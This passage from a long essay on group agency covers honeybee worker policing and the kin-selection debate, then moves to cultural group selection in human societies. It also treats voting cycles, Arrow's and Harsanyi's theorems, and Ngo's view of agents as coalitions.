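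Twyman and Gardner also point out that few species meet their assumption. Biologists have found colonies where a single queen does all the reproducing in only some stingless bees and some ants. Many ant colonies have several breeding queens, and in many bees, wasps and ants the workers can lay eggs that become males. Either brings back selection within the colony, and then all six links fail.

Biologists had long regarded a sterile worker caste as the mark of a superorganism. Gardner and Grafen argue that it is neither necessary nor sufficient. A clonal group can be a superorganism without any sterile members, and sterile workers may still be in conflict with their queen, for example over how many males to rear. A queen is equally related to her sons and daughters, so she does best if the colony invests equally in both. If she mated once, her workers are three times as closely related to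 their sisters as to their brothers, so they do best if the colony invests three times as much in females. Because the queen and her workers have different goals, no single goal explains how the colony divides its investment.

### Cooperation and conflict by degrees

In 2009, the biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann proposed a less demanding way to classify groups, which doesn't depend on any theorem. They rate each group separately on how much its parts cooperate and how much they conflict. An organism is a unit whose parts cooperate a great deal and hardly conflict. The two measures have to be separate because low conflict may only mean that the members have little to do with each other, as with barnacles on a rock, which scarcely cooperate. Members can also both cooperate and conflict, as wolves in a pack do when they hunt together and then fight over who breeds.

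On this view, the parts needn't be relatives or even belong to the same species. A group can also become more or less like an organism over time. *Contextual organismality*, which builds on Queller and Strassmann's criterion, gives the example of microbes that normally compete. When they starve, some species gather into a stalked structure called a fruiting body, from which only some of the cells disperse and survive. The microbes then behave much more like one organism than they did when food was plentiful.

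Gardner and Grafen give the conditions under which it is strictly correct to treat a group as maximising its own success. Many groups don't fully meet them, and Queller and Strassmann provide measures for comparing those groups. A honeybee colony comes close to meeting the conditions because its workers prevent one another from breeding.

### How honeybees police one another

A honeybee worker can't mate, but she has ovaries, and her unfertilised eggs can develop into males. Her relatedness to her own sons is 0.5, compared with 0.25 to the queen's sons, so selection should favour laying. Selection should also shape how she responds when other workers lay, and that response should depend on how many males the queen mated with.

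Suppose the queen mated with k males who each fathered an equal share of the workers. Another worker is then a full sister, with relatedness 0.75, with probability 1/k, and otherwise a half-sister, with relatedness 0.25. The average is 0.25 + 0.5/k. A worker's relatedness to another worker's son is half of this, or 0.125 + 0.25/k. (These figures allow for a male's smaller contribution to future generations. Some biologists leave that out, which doubles every figure for males and changes none of the comparisons.)

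| Number of the queen's mates | Worker's own son | Queen's son | Another worker's son |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.208 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25, and her average relatedness to other workers' sons is 0.125 + 0.25/k, where k is the number of males the queen has mated with. She therefore gains by replacing another worker's son with one of the queen's whenever k is more than 2. Honeybee queens mate with ten or more males, so each worker does best if she lays eggs herself and stops other workers from doing so.

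Honeybees do police one another in this way. Workers inspect the eggs and eat those laid by other workers. In *Male Production*, Ratnieks describes a 1989 experiment in which he and Kirk Visscher used forceps to move queens' and workers' eggs into another colony's comb. An hour later, many of the workers' eggs had gone, while the queens' eggs remained. All 15 colonies they tested discriminated against workers' eggs.

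Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) report in *When Resistance Is Useless* that workers lay about 7% of the male eggs in a honeybee colony, but only 0.1% of adult males are workers' sons, so policing removes about 99% of workers' eggs. Policing also leaves workers little reason to lay, since a worker who lays does less work for the colony and gets almost nothing in return. In their model, once policing destroys more than 99.8% of workers' eggs, no honeybee worker gains by laying. In real colonies with a queen, no more than about one worker in a thousand has active ovaries. Wenseleers and colleagues call this restraint "acquiescence".

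Workers don't need to care about the colony for any of this to happen. Gardner and Grafen conclude that policing is not a group adaptation, because a colony needs policing, among other things, before it can have group adaptations. A worker that eats an egg favours her closer relatives, which might not be best for the colony. Moen similarly explains a committee's verdict by its members' strategies. The difference is that once policing has nearly eliminated competition within a honeybee colony, most of the colony's other traits, such as how it builds comb or divides up foraging, do make sense as ways for the colony to succeed.

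### Does relatedness really explain policing?

Wenseleers and Ratnieks tested the prediction in 2006 with data on 109 species of ants, bees and wasps. Workers policed one another in all 7 of the species studied in which they were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, but in only 7 of the 34 species in which they weren't. As predicted, workers' sons were also rarer in species where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons. They made up an average of 0.14% of males in 15 such species and 14% in 75 species where workers were more closely related to one another's sons.

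The 7 exceptions among the 34 suggest that something else matters, and efficiency is the obvious candidate. Policing could help a colony by discouraging workers from laying eggs instead of working, or harm it by taking up time and destroying good eggs by mistake. In *Evolution of worker policing*, Olejarz, Allen and colleagues (2016) worked out how much efficiency matters by following a policing gene directly, without using relatedness.

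Let p(z) be the share of males that are the queen's sons when a fraction z of the workers police, and let g(z) be the colony's output compared with a colony without policing. When the gene is rare, it enters a colony either through one of the queen's k mates, so that 1/k of the workers carry it, or through one of the queen's own two copies, so that half of them do. If one copy is enough to make a worker police, the gene spreads when

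½[p(1/k) + p(½)] × g(1/k) × g(½) > 2 − g(½) − [1 − p(1/k)] × g(1/k)

If policing has no effect on output, every g is 1 and the condition reduces to p(½) > p(1/k). More police means more of the queen's sons, so this holds when ½ > 1/k, or k > 2, which is the same condition the other method gives.

But small effects on output can reverse the result. Suppose the queen has three mates, and 98% of males are her sons when a third of the workers police and 99% when half do. The gene spreads if policing doesn't change output, but not if policing lowers output by 1%. If it raises output by 1%, policing can spread even where the queen mated only once.

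Olejarz and colleagues complain that supporters of the relatedness theory make it hard to disprove. These supporters count policing under multiple mating as confirmation and attribute policing under single mating to efficiency. The complaint is partly fair, although a species with multiple mating and no policing would still count against the theory. Comparisons within a single species would be better evidence, because species differ in many ways besides mating. So far, the results of such comparisons conflict. A study of nine Saxon wasp colonies found more policing where the queen had mated more than once, but a later study found no such pattern.

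Some individual colonies also don't fit. Queens of the Australian red honey ant mate with two to four males, yet *Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant (Melophorus bagoti)* reports that workers in one field colony were the mothers of 12 of the 18 males. These ants live in nests with many small chambers, where a worker might lay eggs without others noticing. Overall, the evidence supports relatedness as a major cause of policing, but not the only one.

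### The dispute over kin selection

Hamilton's approach is called kin selection. He thought organisms evolve to maximise their "inclusive fitness", which is the number of offspring an animal has, minus those it owes to help from its neighbours, plus the offspring its own help gave others, multiplied by relatedness. In 2010, Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson argued in *Nature* that this method depends on restrictive assumptions and adds little to ordinary calculations of how genes spread. They also proposed a model in which eusociality begins when a gene keeps daughters at the nest to help, and they treated the workers as extensions of the queen. Wilson had been one of kin selection's main advocates (Woodford 2019, *Evaluating inclusive fitness*). One of the critical replies, published in 2011, had 137 signatories.

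Some of the disagreement is about mathematics, but the claims about insects are easier to test. In *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, Liao, Rong and Queller (2015) extended the 2010 model and found that its conclusions depended on the particular cases its creators had considered. The model had implicitly assumed high relatedness throughout. When Liao, Rong and Queller lowered relatedness, eusociality became harder to evolve. When they let workers' own genes determine whether they stayed, workers could evolve to be in conflict with the queen.

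Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality*, replied that these situations were hypothetical and irrelevant to how eusociality arose. They added that the 2010 paper had never meant that relatedness was unimportant, only that when relatedness is high and constant, other factors determine which species become eusocial. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, answered that this is obvious from Hamilton's rule, because if r stays the same, only b and c can make a difference. On that point, the two sides seem to agree about the biology but not about who should get the credit.

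The best evidence about the role of relatedness comes from the history of mating. If close relatedness were unimportant, eusociality should sometimes have arisen in species whose females mated with many males. In 2008, William Hughes and colleagues used data on 267 species of ants, bees and wasps to reconstruct the ancestral mating habits of eight groups that had evolved eusociality separately. In all eight, females originally mated with one male, and multiple mating came later. Twyman and Gardner's result helps to explain this order, because once workers can no longer found colonies of their own, the colony can keep adapting even at low relatedness. A queen with more sperm can also produce a larger workforce.

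Jacobus Boomsma developed this into a general theory, which Bourke summarises. A worker caste can become permanent only if the founding pair stay committed for life, so that a worker is always as closely related to her siblings as she would be to her own young. Many monogamous animals never became eusocial, so the theory also requires helping to be more productive than breeding for many generations.

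Biologists still disagree about how to calculate inclusive fitness. Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions argue that Hamilton's calculation gives absurd answers. They imagine a species in which one member of a pair has two offspring only if the other helps. On their reading, Hamilton's calculation leaves out offspring that the breeder owes to help, so the breeder scores zero, which implies that everyone should help and no one should breed. They propose "folk inclusive fitness", a measure that also counts the effects of help received. Wild and West reply in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (2026) that Hamilton meant to leave out only help that differs from the population average, and that his calculation then gives the right answer.

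### Where the colony's unity gives out

Whichever method biologists use, they still have to account for colonies whose members work against each other. Nowak co-wrote *Evolution of worker policing*, which doesn't use inclusive fitness but still concerns workers that kill other workers' sons.

Bourke traces such conflicts back to the beginning of eusociality by considering three decisions that a young female might have faced, even in a family with one faithful pair of parents:

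- Whether to stay and help. Her relatedness to siblings and to offspring is the same, 0.5, and so is every other worker's. Nobody disagrees.
- Whether to grow into a worker or a queen. If she becomes a worker, a sister may become a queen in her place, and she gets nieces and nephews (0.375 in bees) in exchange for offspring (0.5). She would do better as a queen, but the colony needs workers.
- Whether to replace her mother as the breeder. She loses nothing by it, since she exchanges siblings for offspring. But her mother gets grandchildren in exchange for children, and her sisters get nieces and nephews in exchange for siblings.

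The cells of a newly formed body have no such conflicts, because they are all clones and it makes no genetic difference which of them becomes an egg. The members of a family are not clones, even when the parents mate only with each other. Bourke therefore thinks the comparison between colonies and bodies is incomplete, while Boomsma thinks conflict had little to do with the origin of either.

A conflict of interest needn't lead to a fight. Honeybee workers would gain by raising full sisters rather than half-sisters as queens, but they don't try because they can't reliably tell them apart. A larva may be unable to control whether it becomes a queen, because the adults control how much it eats. But some conflicts do become open, as in the stingless bee *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, where some larvae in worker cells develop into dwarf queens and the workers kill them.

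Bumblebee colonies can go from cooperation to conflict within a single season. Their queens usually mate once, and for most of the summer the workers rear the queen's young. Late in the year, when the colony produces males, the queen and workers start to attack each other and eat each other's eggs, as *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* describes. Workers sometimes kill the queen. A biologist can explain most of what the colony does in July by treating it as one agent that is trying to reproduce, but by September has to consider what the queen and each worker would gain.

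## Whether nations and cultures are shaped by selection as colonies are

Most citizens of a modern nation are strangers and not close relatives, yet they pay for each other's schools and sometimes fight in each other's defence. Some biologists and anthropologists explain this partly by competition between human groups, and a few think people have gone part of the way to forming superorganisms. If they are right, a nation may act as one for some of the same reasons a honeybee colony does. Comparisons between societies and living bodies are much older than evolutionary theory, and *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* finds them in Plato, Hobbes and the sociologist Émile Durkheim. Evolutionary theory adds an account of how separate individuals could gradually become parts of a larger individual.

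### Are humans eusocial?

E. O. Wilson, one of the three biologists who attacked kin selection in 2010, argued in *The Social Conquest of Earth* (2012) that humans are eusocial too, because several generations live together in groups, divide up the work and make sacrifices for each other. *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution* notes that Wilson also saw similar results in people and social insects, which have both taken over much of the world.

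Wilson explained human morality by selection at two levels. He traced cowardice and hypocrisy to selection within groups, which favours selfish people, and honour and duty to selection between groups, which favours altruists.

Humans aren't eusocial by the definition biologists use for insects, because human societies don't divide into breeders and non-breeders. In *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that kinship explains a bee's sacrifice but not a soldier's. A soldier who dies for a nation of strangers protects few extra copies of his own genes.

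Wilson's account also requires groups to differ genetically, since selection can't favour one group's genes over another's if the two are alike. Neighbouring peoples intermarry and migrate, which keeps them genetically similar. Many researchers who think competition between human groups matters therefore focus on cultural differences instead.

### How customs spread between groups

In cultural group selection, customs and institutions spread because groups that have them outlast or outgrow other groups, or because other groups copy them. Charles Darwin had a similar idea in *The Descent of Man*, where he wrote that a tribe of brave, loyal and helpful people would defeat most other tribes.

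A custom can spread in three ways. Groups that follow it may grow, split and replace groups that don't. People in a struggling group may copy a more successful neighbouring group, or they may move to that group and adopt its customs. Replacement is slow: in 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated that a useful custom would need 500 to 1,000 years to reach most groups in a region this way, based on the rate at which groups in Papua New Guinea died out.

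Selection could not shape whole cultures if migration blended them as fast as it blends genes. The science writer Razib Khan, in *Unitary mindfulness in collective action*, gives the example of women who join a dominant people. Their children inherit half their genes from their mothers but may grow up with only their fathers' language and values. Conformity and the punishment of rule-breakers also keep groups distinct. People on either side of Switzerland's language border are almost identical genetically, yet *How culture shapes choices related to fertility and mortality* found that lasting cultural differences affect their choices about health and having children.

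*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) illustrates the process with two imaginary norms. Under norm X, herders may not steal livestock from anyone else who follows X. Under norm Y, they may steal from anyone except relatives. People who live under Y keep robbing each other, so over time they have fewer children, move away or copy the followers of X. A single herder can't solve the problem by switching to X, because the neighbours would go on stealing.

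### When selection between groups wins

Some customs are costly to the people who follow them, as when a man risks his life in a raid that will feed everyone. Whether such a custom spreads depends on three quantities:

- B is how much more successful the average member is in a group where everyone follows the custom than in one where nobody does.
- C is how much less successful a follower is than a non-follower in the same group.
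- F is the share of the variation in the custom that lies between groups. If F is 0, every group has the same mix of followers and non-followers. If F is 1, each group consists entirely of one or the other.

In Price's equation, which Gardner and Grafen applied to colonies, selection between groups pushes the custom up in proportion to B × F, and selection within groups pushes it down in proportion to C × (1 − F). The custom spreads if the upward push is stronger, which means that

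B/C > (1 − F)/F

This condition is Hamilton's rule in another form. If b is the benefit to the group before subtracting the followers' loss, C, then B = b − C and the condition becomes Fb > C, with F in place of relatedness.

Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality*, compared F for culture and for genes. They calculated the cultural figures from neighbouring countries' answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll on beliefs and attitudes. Their median F was 0.066 for culture and 0.0032 for genes. From these medians, Khan calculated that B/C would have to exceed 14.15 for culture and 311.5 for genes.

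Suppose that following a custom makes people 1% less successful than others in their group. With the cultural figure, the custom can still spread if a group where everyone follows it does more than about 14% better than a group where nobody does. A gene that reduced its carriers' success by the same 1% would have to make the group more than four times as successful. It is hard to think of a behaviour that would do that, but a custom that saves a group from being conquered might well make it 14% more successful.

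| What differs between groups | F | B/C must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Genes, neighbouring populations (median) | 0.0032 | 311.5 |
| Culture, neighbouring countries (median) | 0.066 | 14.2 |
| Culture, most similar pair of four Kenyan peoples | 0.087 | 10.5 |
| Culture, least similar pair of the four | 0.215 | 3.7 |
| Genes, one estimate for early hunter-gatherers | 0.076 | 12.2 |

The last row comes from the economist Samuel Bowles, who thinks selection between groups did shape the genes behind human altruism. If his figure is right, the threshold for genes in the distant past was slightly lower than the threshold for culture between countries today. Bell and colleagues doubt that data from living populations support so high a figure, but they accept that nobody knows how different the small groups of the last ice age were. Khan expects that their cultures differed more than their genes in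 any case.

The result also depends on which groups one compares. Only about 1–2% of the variation in people's values lies between ethnic groups within a country, which raises the threshold to between 49 and 99. F only sets the threshold, so someone would have to measure B and C to show that a real custom passes it. Many of the attitudes in a survey may make no difference to how well a country does.

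For many customs, though, C isn't positive. Once nearly everyone in a country drives on the left, a driver who conforms is safer than one who doesn't. Punishment can also make conforming the better choice. Among the Turkana, who herd livestock in northern Kenya, age mates beat and fine men who show cowardice on a cattle raid, so a man may be better off fighting. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, replying to Pinker, points out that when a custom is stable, selection within groups has no net effect on it, and only differences between groups matter. Even a small F is then enough.

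A high F can also be a hindrance. *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* (2024) shows this for cases where people gain by combining different skills. Whale hunters, for example, rely on a harpooner, a sailmaker and a blacksmith. If each group contained only one kind of specialist, F would be 1 and no group would be able to catch whales.

### Kenyan herders and ancient empires

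If competition between groups has shaped people's norms of cooperation, people should be more willing to cooperate with groups whose culture resembles their own. Handley and Mathew tested this with four Kenyan herding peoples, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. They asked 759 people about 49 norms on matters such as raiding, crime and family life, and used the answers to calculate F for each pair of groups. They also presented 16 situations in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing relief food with a hungry woman, and varied the stranger's group.

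F ranged from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans or territorial sections of the same people, and from 0.087 to 0.215 between different peoples. An increase in F from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted chance that someone would approve of cooperating. Differences in norms about raiding had the strongest effect, which fits the theory because raids help decide who gets the animals and the grazing land.

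Distance had no significant effect of its own, but groups that lived further apart also differed more in culture. The correlation was 0.93, so it is hard to be sure which one matters. One exception was that the Rendille were more willing to cooperate with the Samburu, who are militarily stronger, than with another Rendille clan. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have worked out this norm by deliberation. If so, it looks more like foreign policy than the result of selection.

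Historians have much longer records. In 2013, Peter Turchin and colleagues simulated Africa, Europe and Asia as a grid of squares 100 kilometres wide, in which farming communities fought their neighbours. Winners annexed losers and sometimes imposed their institutions on them. The institutions that held large societies together were burdensome and easily lost. Chariots, cavalry and other military technology spread outward from the steppe and made wars more intense.

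Turchin and colleagues then compared the large states that formed in the simulation with those that existed between 1500 BC and AD 1500. The simulation explained 65% of the variation in where and when such states arose, while a version without the spread of military technology explained only 16%. This is good evidence that military technology mattered, but weaker evidence that selection spread the institutions, because both versions were built on that assumption.

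In 2022, Turchin and colleagues compared 17 possible causes of social complexity using Seshat, a databank on past societies. The best explanation combined productive agriculture with military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. The two causes could reinforce each other. According to *Spread of the cycles*, farming states had about three times the population density of farming regions without states, and better harvests helped them maintain armies. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that societies have also often become smaller and simpler, though less often than they have become more complex.

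In 2019, a team that included Turchin used Seshat to argue that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies had become large. Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that this conclusion depended on treating missing evidence of such beliefs as evidence that people didn't hold them. The team retracted the paper in 2021 but stood by the conclusion. The retraction doesn't refute the work on warfare, but gaps in the record could affect that work too, since an ancient army may have had horsemen without leaving any trace of them. Independent checks are scarce. The review *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* found eight quantitative studies of how social complexity evolved, and six of them used Seshat.

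### A transition from genes to culture

Biologists call it an "evolutionary transition in individuality" when separate individuals come to form a larger one, as cells did in bodies and insects did in colonies. In *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, Waring and Wood (2021) argue that humans are going through such a transition because culture is taking over from genes as their main system of inheritance.

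Part of the argument is about speed. Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, compare the two systems with an equation from animal breeding:

ΔZ = h²S/G

ΔZ is how fast a trait changes, h² is the share of its variation that is inherited, S is how far the individuals who pass the trait on differ from the average, and G is the time between generations. For genes, G is about the age at which people have children. For culture, it is the time between learning something and teaching it, which may be minutes. If h² and S are the same, a skill that people pass on a year after learning it can change 25 times as fast as a trait that parents pass on at age 25.

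Culture often solves problems for a whole society, sometimes at its members' expense. The first farmers were less healthy and less well nourished than the people before them, yet organised and well-armed agricultural states spread over most of the world. Waring and Wood also conclude that as culture becomes more important relative to genes in human evolution, groups should become more important relative to individuals. According to Nautilus' *Has Culture Overtaken Genes in Human Evolution*, they suggest that people could eventually form "superorganisms" that adapt through cultural change.

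They propose two measures to track this. One is the share of people's traits that culture determines rather than genes. The other is the share of the variation in people's survival and reproduction that lies between groups. If nearly all of that variation lay between groups, a person's chances of surviving and reproducing would depend almost entirely on their group.

That second measure could mislead. Suppose one village stands on a flood plain and another on a hill. Most of the variation in survival might then be between the villages rather than within them, even if neither village had any organisation. Waring and Wood would need to show that the differences come from what the groups do.

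Other researchers disagree about how far the transition has gone. Some think language and institutions have already completed it, but Waring and Wood report that the more common view is that it is unfinished. Stephen Stearns suggests it may have stalled, because migration makes groups genetically alike and trade makes them depend on each other. Eörs Szathmáry thinks human groups are too short-lived for a purely biological transition. Waring and Wood answer that cultural groups can stay distinct and compete while their members' genes mix.

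### What nations lack that colonies have

Pinker accepts that some societies have beaten others because of their laws, armies or religions, but thinks that calling this natural selection adds nothing to ordinary history. Selection explains why living things look designed, because blind copying errors accumulate over many generations if they help their bearers make more copies. Pinker finds no such process in the usual examples of group selection. People judge a society's success by its wealth or power, not by its number of descendants. Its leaders devise new institutions on purpose. The Roman Empire spread by conquering its neighbours, not by producing slightly different copies of itself that came to outnumber other societies.

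Some human groups have something like offspring. People who spoke Austronesian languages settled one Pacific island after another and founded new societies that inherited customs from the old ones. When Thomas Currie and colleagues compared these societies in 2010, the best model was one in which political organisation became more or less complex one step at a time, as one would expect if each society started from what it had inherited. Rome also passed on its law. The Church preserved it, and the merchants of medieval Genoa later adopted a legal system modelled on it, but this did not make Genoa a new Roman Empire. A honeybee colony, by contrast, produces whole new colonies. If institutions can pass separately from one state to another, then the institutions evolve rather than the states, and states are less like colonies.

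Pinker's point about deliberate design is strong for some institutions and weak for others. If a ruler introduces conscription to win wars and it works, the ruler's plan explains most of what happened. But people often follow institutions without understanding how they work and can't foresee all their effects, which leaves more for selection to explain.

Pinker also denies that people have evolved to sacrifice themselves for their groups as bees do. States have relied on slaves, conscripts and mercenaries, and armies have shot soldiers who refused to advance. He cites Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd's study of Turkana warfare, as do supporters of cultural group selection. The average raiding party has 315 men, most of them not close relatives, and no chief can order them to go. Pinker stresses that men hang back unless others shame or punish them. Supporters emphasise that the norm of punishing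 cowards makes such large raids possible. Both can be right, since the study counts against Wilson's view that warriors are like soldier ants but fits the view that competition has favoured groups with effective norms.

The Turkana punish cowardice, much as honeybees police egg-laying, but they don't stop each other from having children. Most people in human societies generally can raise families of their own, so selection continues within groups. Gardner and Grafen count a group as a superorganism only if competition within it is negligible, and nations are far from meeting that standard.

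People can also leave their groups and belong to several at once. Each Turkana belongs to one of 24 clans, which cut across 18 territorial sections, and may also attend a church with members all over the world. A worker bee belongs to only one colony. If selection acts on several of a person's groups, it may favour conflicting customs, and it isn't clear which group would be the superorganism.

### Adapted customs and cultures that choose

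If cultural group selection has been as powerful as its supporters think, many customs have functions that nobody intended. For example, cooks in ancient Mexico boiled maize with lime or ash. This releases the vitamin niacin and prevents pellagra, a disease that later killed many people in Europe and the United States who ate maize prepared in other ways. The cooks did not know about niacin, but their recipe may have survived partly because communities that used it were healthier.

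The recipe is well adapted to preventing pellagra, but no one had to represent the disease or choose lime to prevent it. In Ngo's terms, the recipe has something like a design objective without a goal of its own. A whole culture may consist of thousands of such useful customs. It would then be like Pettit's sunflower, whose parts serve it well although it has no beliefs or desires.

Some scholars go further and describe society as "superorganic", an idea that Waring and Wood trace to Herbert Spencer and the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber. They report that critics said this treats an abstraction as a thing, and that anthropologists increasingly agree that cultural organisation can express agency above the level of the individual. Whether a culture has such agency, and not just the organised groups within it, has to be judged on the arguments.

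We can't explain what people do without mentioning their culture, as the Swiss language border illustrates. This is the most obvious argument for treating cultures as agents, but List's argument requires that we can't do without ascribing *agency*. Climate also helps explain what people eat and how they build their houses, and that doesn't make it an agent.

Another argument compares selection to learning. Over centuries, human groups try many customs and the useful ones tend to survive, much as a person learns by trial and error. But a person who learns from a mistake is still there to act on the lesson. In the slow process that Soltis, Boyd and Richerson studied, groups with worse customs disappear without learning anything, and the surviving groups may never have tried the alternatives. Perhaps the whole set of competing groups can be said to learn, but that set isn't a culture, and it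 doesn't act on its surroundings to achieve a goal.

Pettit's question about the rescuers on the beach is a better test: what would the group have done if circumstances had been different? We can apply it to the claim that French culture resists English words. The Académie française, which publishes a dictionary and advises on usage, could consider a new English word, reject it, propose a French one and change its mind if the proposal failed. It has members, procedures and a standing purpose, so it is a reasonable candidate for agency. But the millions of people who speak French have no procedure for deciding on a word together. Many of them say "mail" although the Académie prefers "courriel", and this doesn't break any decision that French speakers made as a group.

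Selection and agency can also occur together. Economists have long compared competition between firms to natural selection, since well-run firms survive and badly run ones close. A firm may owe its success to a routine that nobody in it understands, and also have a board that weighs evidence and sets its aims. The routine makes the firm adapted, and the board helps make it a candidate for agency. A new firm could have such a board without any history of selection.

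Pinker's point about deliberate design also matters here. The more a group's customs result from someone's foresight, the less selection is needed to explain them and the more reason there is to look for an agent. But that agent will be whoever had the foresight, such as a ruler, the Rendille elders or a parliament. If the speakers of a threatened language set up a council to run schools and decide on spelling, the council may become an agent that acts on behalf of their culture, but the language and customs it protects would still be unable to choose anything.

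## Whether a group's goals are consistent enough for agency

A council that protects a language can act as an agent only if it has reasonably definite goals. The discursive dilemma concerns what a group judges to be true, but majorities can also have inconsistent preferences, even when each member's preferences are consistent. Individualists can take this as evidence that only the members have goals. Realists can reply that many groups organise themselves well enough to have goals that explain what they do. Which side is right depends on how much coherence an agent needs and how much groups have.

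### A majority that goes round in circles

Suppose the council has three members and one grant, which it can spend on a school, a radio station or a dictionary. The members rank the projects like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | School | Radio | Dictionary |
| Member 2 | Radio | Dictionary | School |
| Member 3 | Dictionary | School | Radio |

Members 1 and 3 prefer the school to the radio station, members 1 and 2 prefer the radio station to the dictionary, and members 2 and 3 prefer the dictionary to the school. Each member's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century that this can happen.

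A council that always follows its majority can lose money this way. Suppose each member cares more about the choice of project than about a fee of £1,000, and the council starts with the school. The ministry that pays the grant offers to switch it to the dictionary for £1,000, and members 2 and 3 accept. Next it offers the radio station for another £1,000, and members 1 and 2 accept. Then it offers the school again for another £1,000, and members 1 and 3 accept. The council now has the school again and £3,000 less. All three members think this is worse than having done nothing, yet each voted for two of the three switches.

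Economists call this a "money pump" and use the same story to argue that one person's preferences shouldn't form a cycle. A council can protect itself by looking ahead. If the members know that all three offers are coming, and that the ministry will leave as soon as they refuse one, a majority will accept the first and refuse the second, because accepting the second would lead back to the school at a total cost of £3,000. The council then pays £1,000 and gets a dictionary. If it instead required unanimity for any switch, it would keep the school, but only because it started there.

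Cycles matter even if nobody exploits them. Suppose the council votes first on two of the projects and then on the winner against the third. Whichever project the chair holds back for the second vote will win. If it is the dictionary, the school beats the radio station and then loses to the dictionary. We can't explain this result by saying the council wanted the dictionary most, since a majority preferred the radio station to it. We have to mention the order in which the chair held the votes, and Moen's view of groups is most convincing in cases like this.

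Such cases may not be common. If each member were equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, 12 of the 216 combinations (about 5.6%) would produce a cycle. Real opinions aren't random, and people who broadly agree about what the options are like will often rank them in ways that rule out cycles.

### Arrow's theorem

The council could use a different voting rule, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the middle of the twentieth century that every rule has some drawback of this kind. Suppose a group has at least two members and at least three options, and wants a rule that turns the members' rankings into one ranking for the group, without cycles. Arrow showed that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

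- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how its members rank those two.
- No member is a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's preferences whatever the others think.

Majority voting meets all four conditions but doesn't always produce a ranking. A points system always produces one (possibly with ties) but breaks the third condition. Say the council grows to five members, who give two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three members rank the school first, the radio station second and the dictionary third. The other two rank the radio station first, the dictionary second and the school last. The radio station wins with 7 points, against 6 for the school and 2 for the dictionary.

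Now the two members in the minority read a draft of the dictionary, dislike it and move it to last place, below the school. The school wins by 8 points to 7, so the council has changed its mind about whether the school is better than the radio station, even though none of its members has.

Arrow's theorem doesn't show that groups can't have consistent goals. As with the discursive dilemma, consistency is easier to achieve if the members' opinions are alike or if a chair can settle conflicts. The theorem also applies only to rules that use nothing but members' rankings of the options. A rule that takes account of how strongly members prefer one option to another has more ways to produce consistent goals.

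### Harsanyi's theorem and the question of weights

Utility functions can measure strength of preference through people's attitudes to risk. If someone is indifferent between the radio station and a coin toss that leads to either the school or the dictionary, the radio station lies halfway between the other two in that person's utility. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 what follows if everyone involved has such a utility function. Suppose that each member maximises expected utility, that the group does too, that all of them use the same probabilities, and that the group goes along with its members whenever they are unanimous. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions:

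W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Other formulas fail because they can lead a group to overrule a preference that all its members share. Suppose a group of two multiplies its members' utilities to avoid leaving anyone with nothing. A safe plan gives each member a utility of 1, so the product is 1. A risky plan gives one member 4 and the other 0, depending on a coin toss, so the product is 0 either way and the group chooses the safe plan. But both members prefer the risky plan, because each expects 2 from it and only 1 from the safe one. Adding the utilities gives 4 for the risky plan and 2 for the safe one, which agrees with the members' preference.

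Neither the theorem nor the members' preferences fix the weights. If we doubled all the numbers in one member's utility function, it would describe the same preferences but count twice as much in the sum. So somebody has to decide how to compare one person's gains with another's, and how much each person should count. Harsanyi favoured counting everyone equally, but that is a separate moral principle the group has to accept. In a company, the weights might depend on who owns the most shares, and in a state on what the drafters of the constitution agreed. An individualist can fairly say that whoever set the weights chose the group's goal. A realist can answer that the goal may still guide the group long after those people have gone.

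### Agents as coalitions

Richard Ngo, who included coherence among his six traits of agency, has since argued that a single utility function is a poor model of a group and even of one intelligent mind. In 2025, he proposed thinking of agents as coalitions of smaller agents, which cooperate and compete and may be coalitions themselves.

Ngo's main example involves Alice and Bob, who each want as much cake as possible, with every extra slice worth the same as the last. By Harsanyi's theorem, if they merge into one maximiser, it must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. If the weights differ, whoever has the higher one gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent is indifferent to how the cake is divided, so a tiny bribe could persuade it to give everything to one of them. Alice and Bob might prefer to toss a coin for the cake, but a maximiser of expected utility can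 never prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. Whoever lost the toss would also have good reason to break the agreement.

People can also lie about their utilities, so Ngo thinks that agents who can't guarantee each other's honesty will agree on an "incentive-compatible" procedure, one that each does best by following. For example, Alice cuts the cake and Bob chooses a piece. For larger problems, members could each control one type of decision, vote between pairs of options, or take turns at random. It makes sense to bargain over procedures rather than results because nobody can list every situation the coalition will face.

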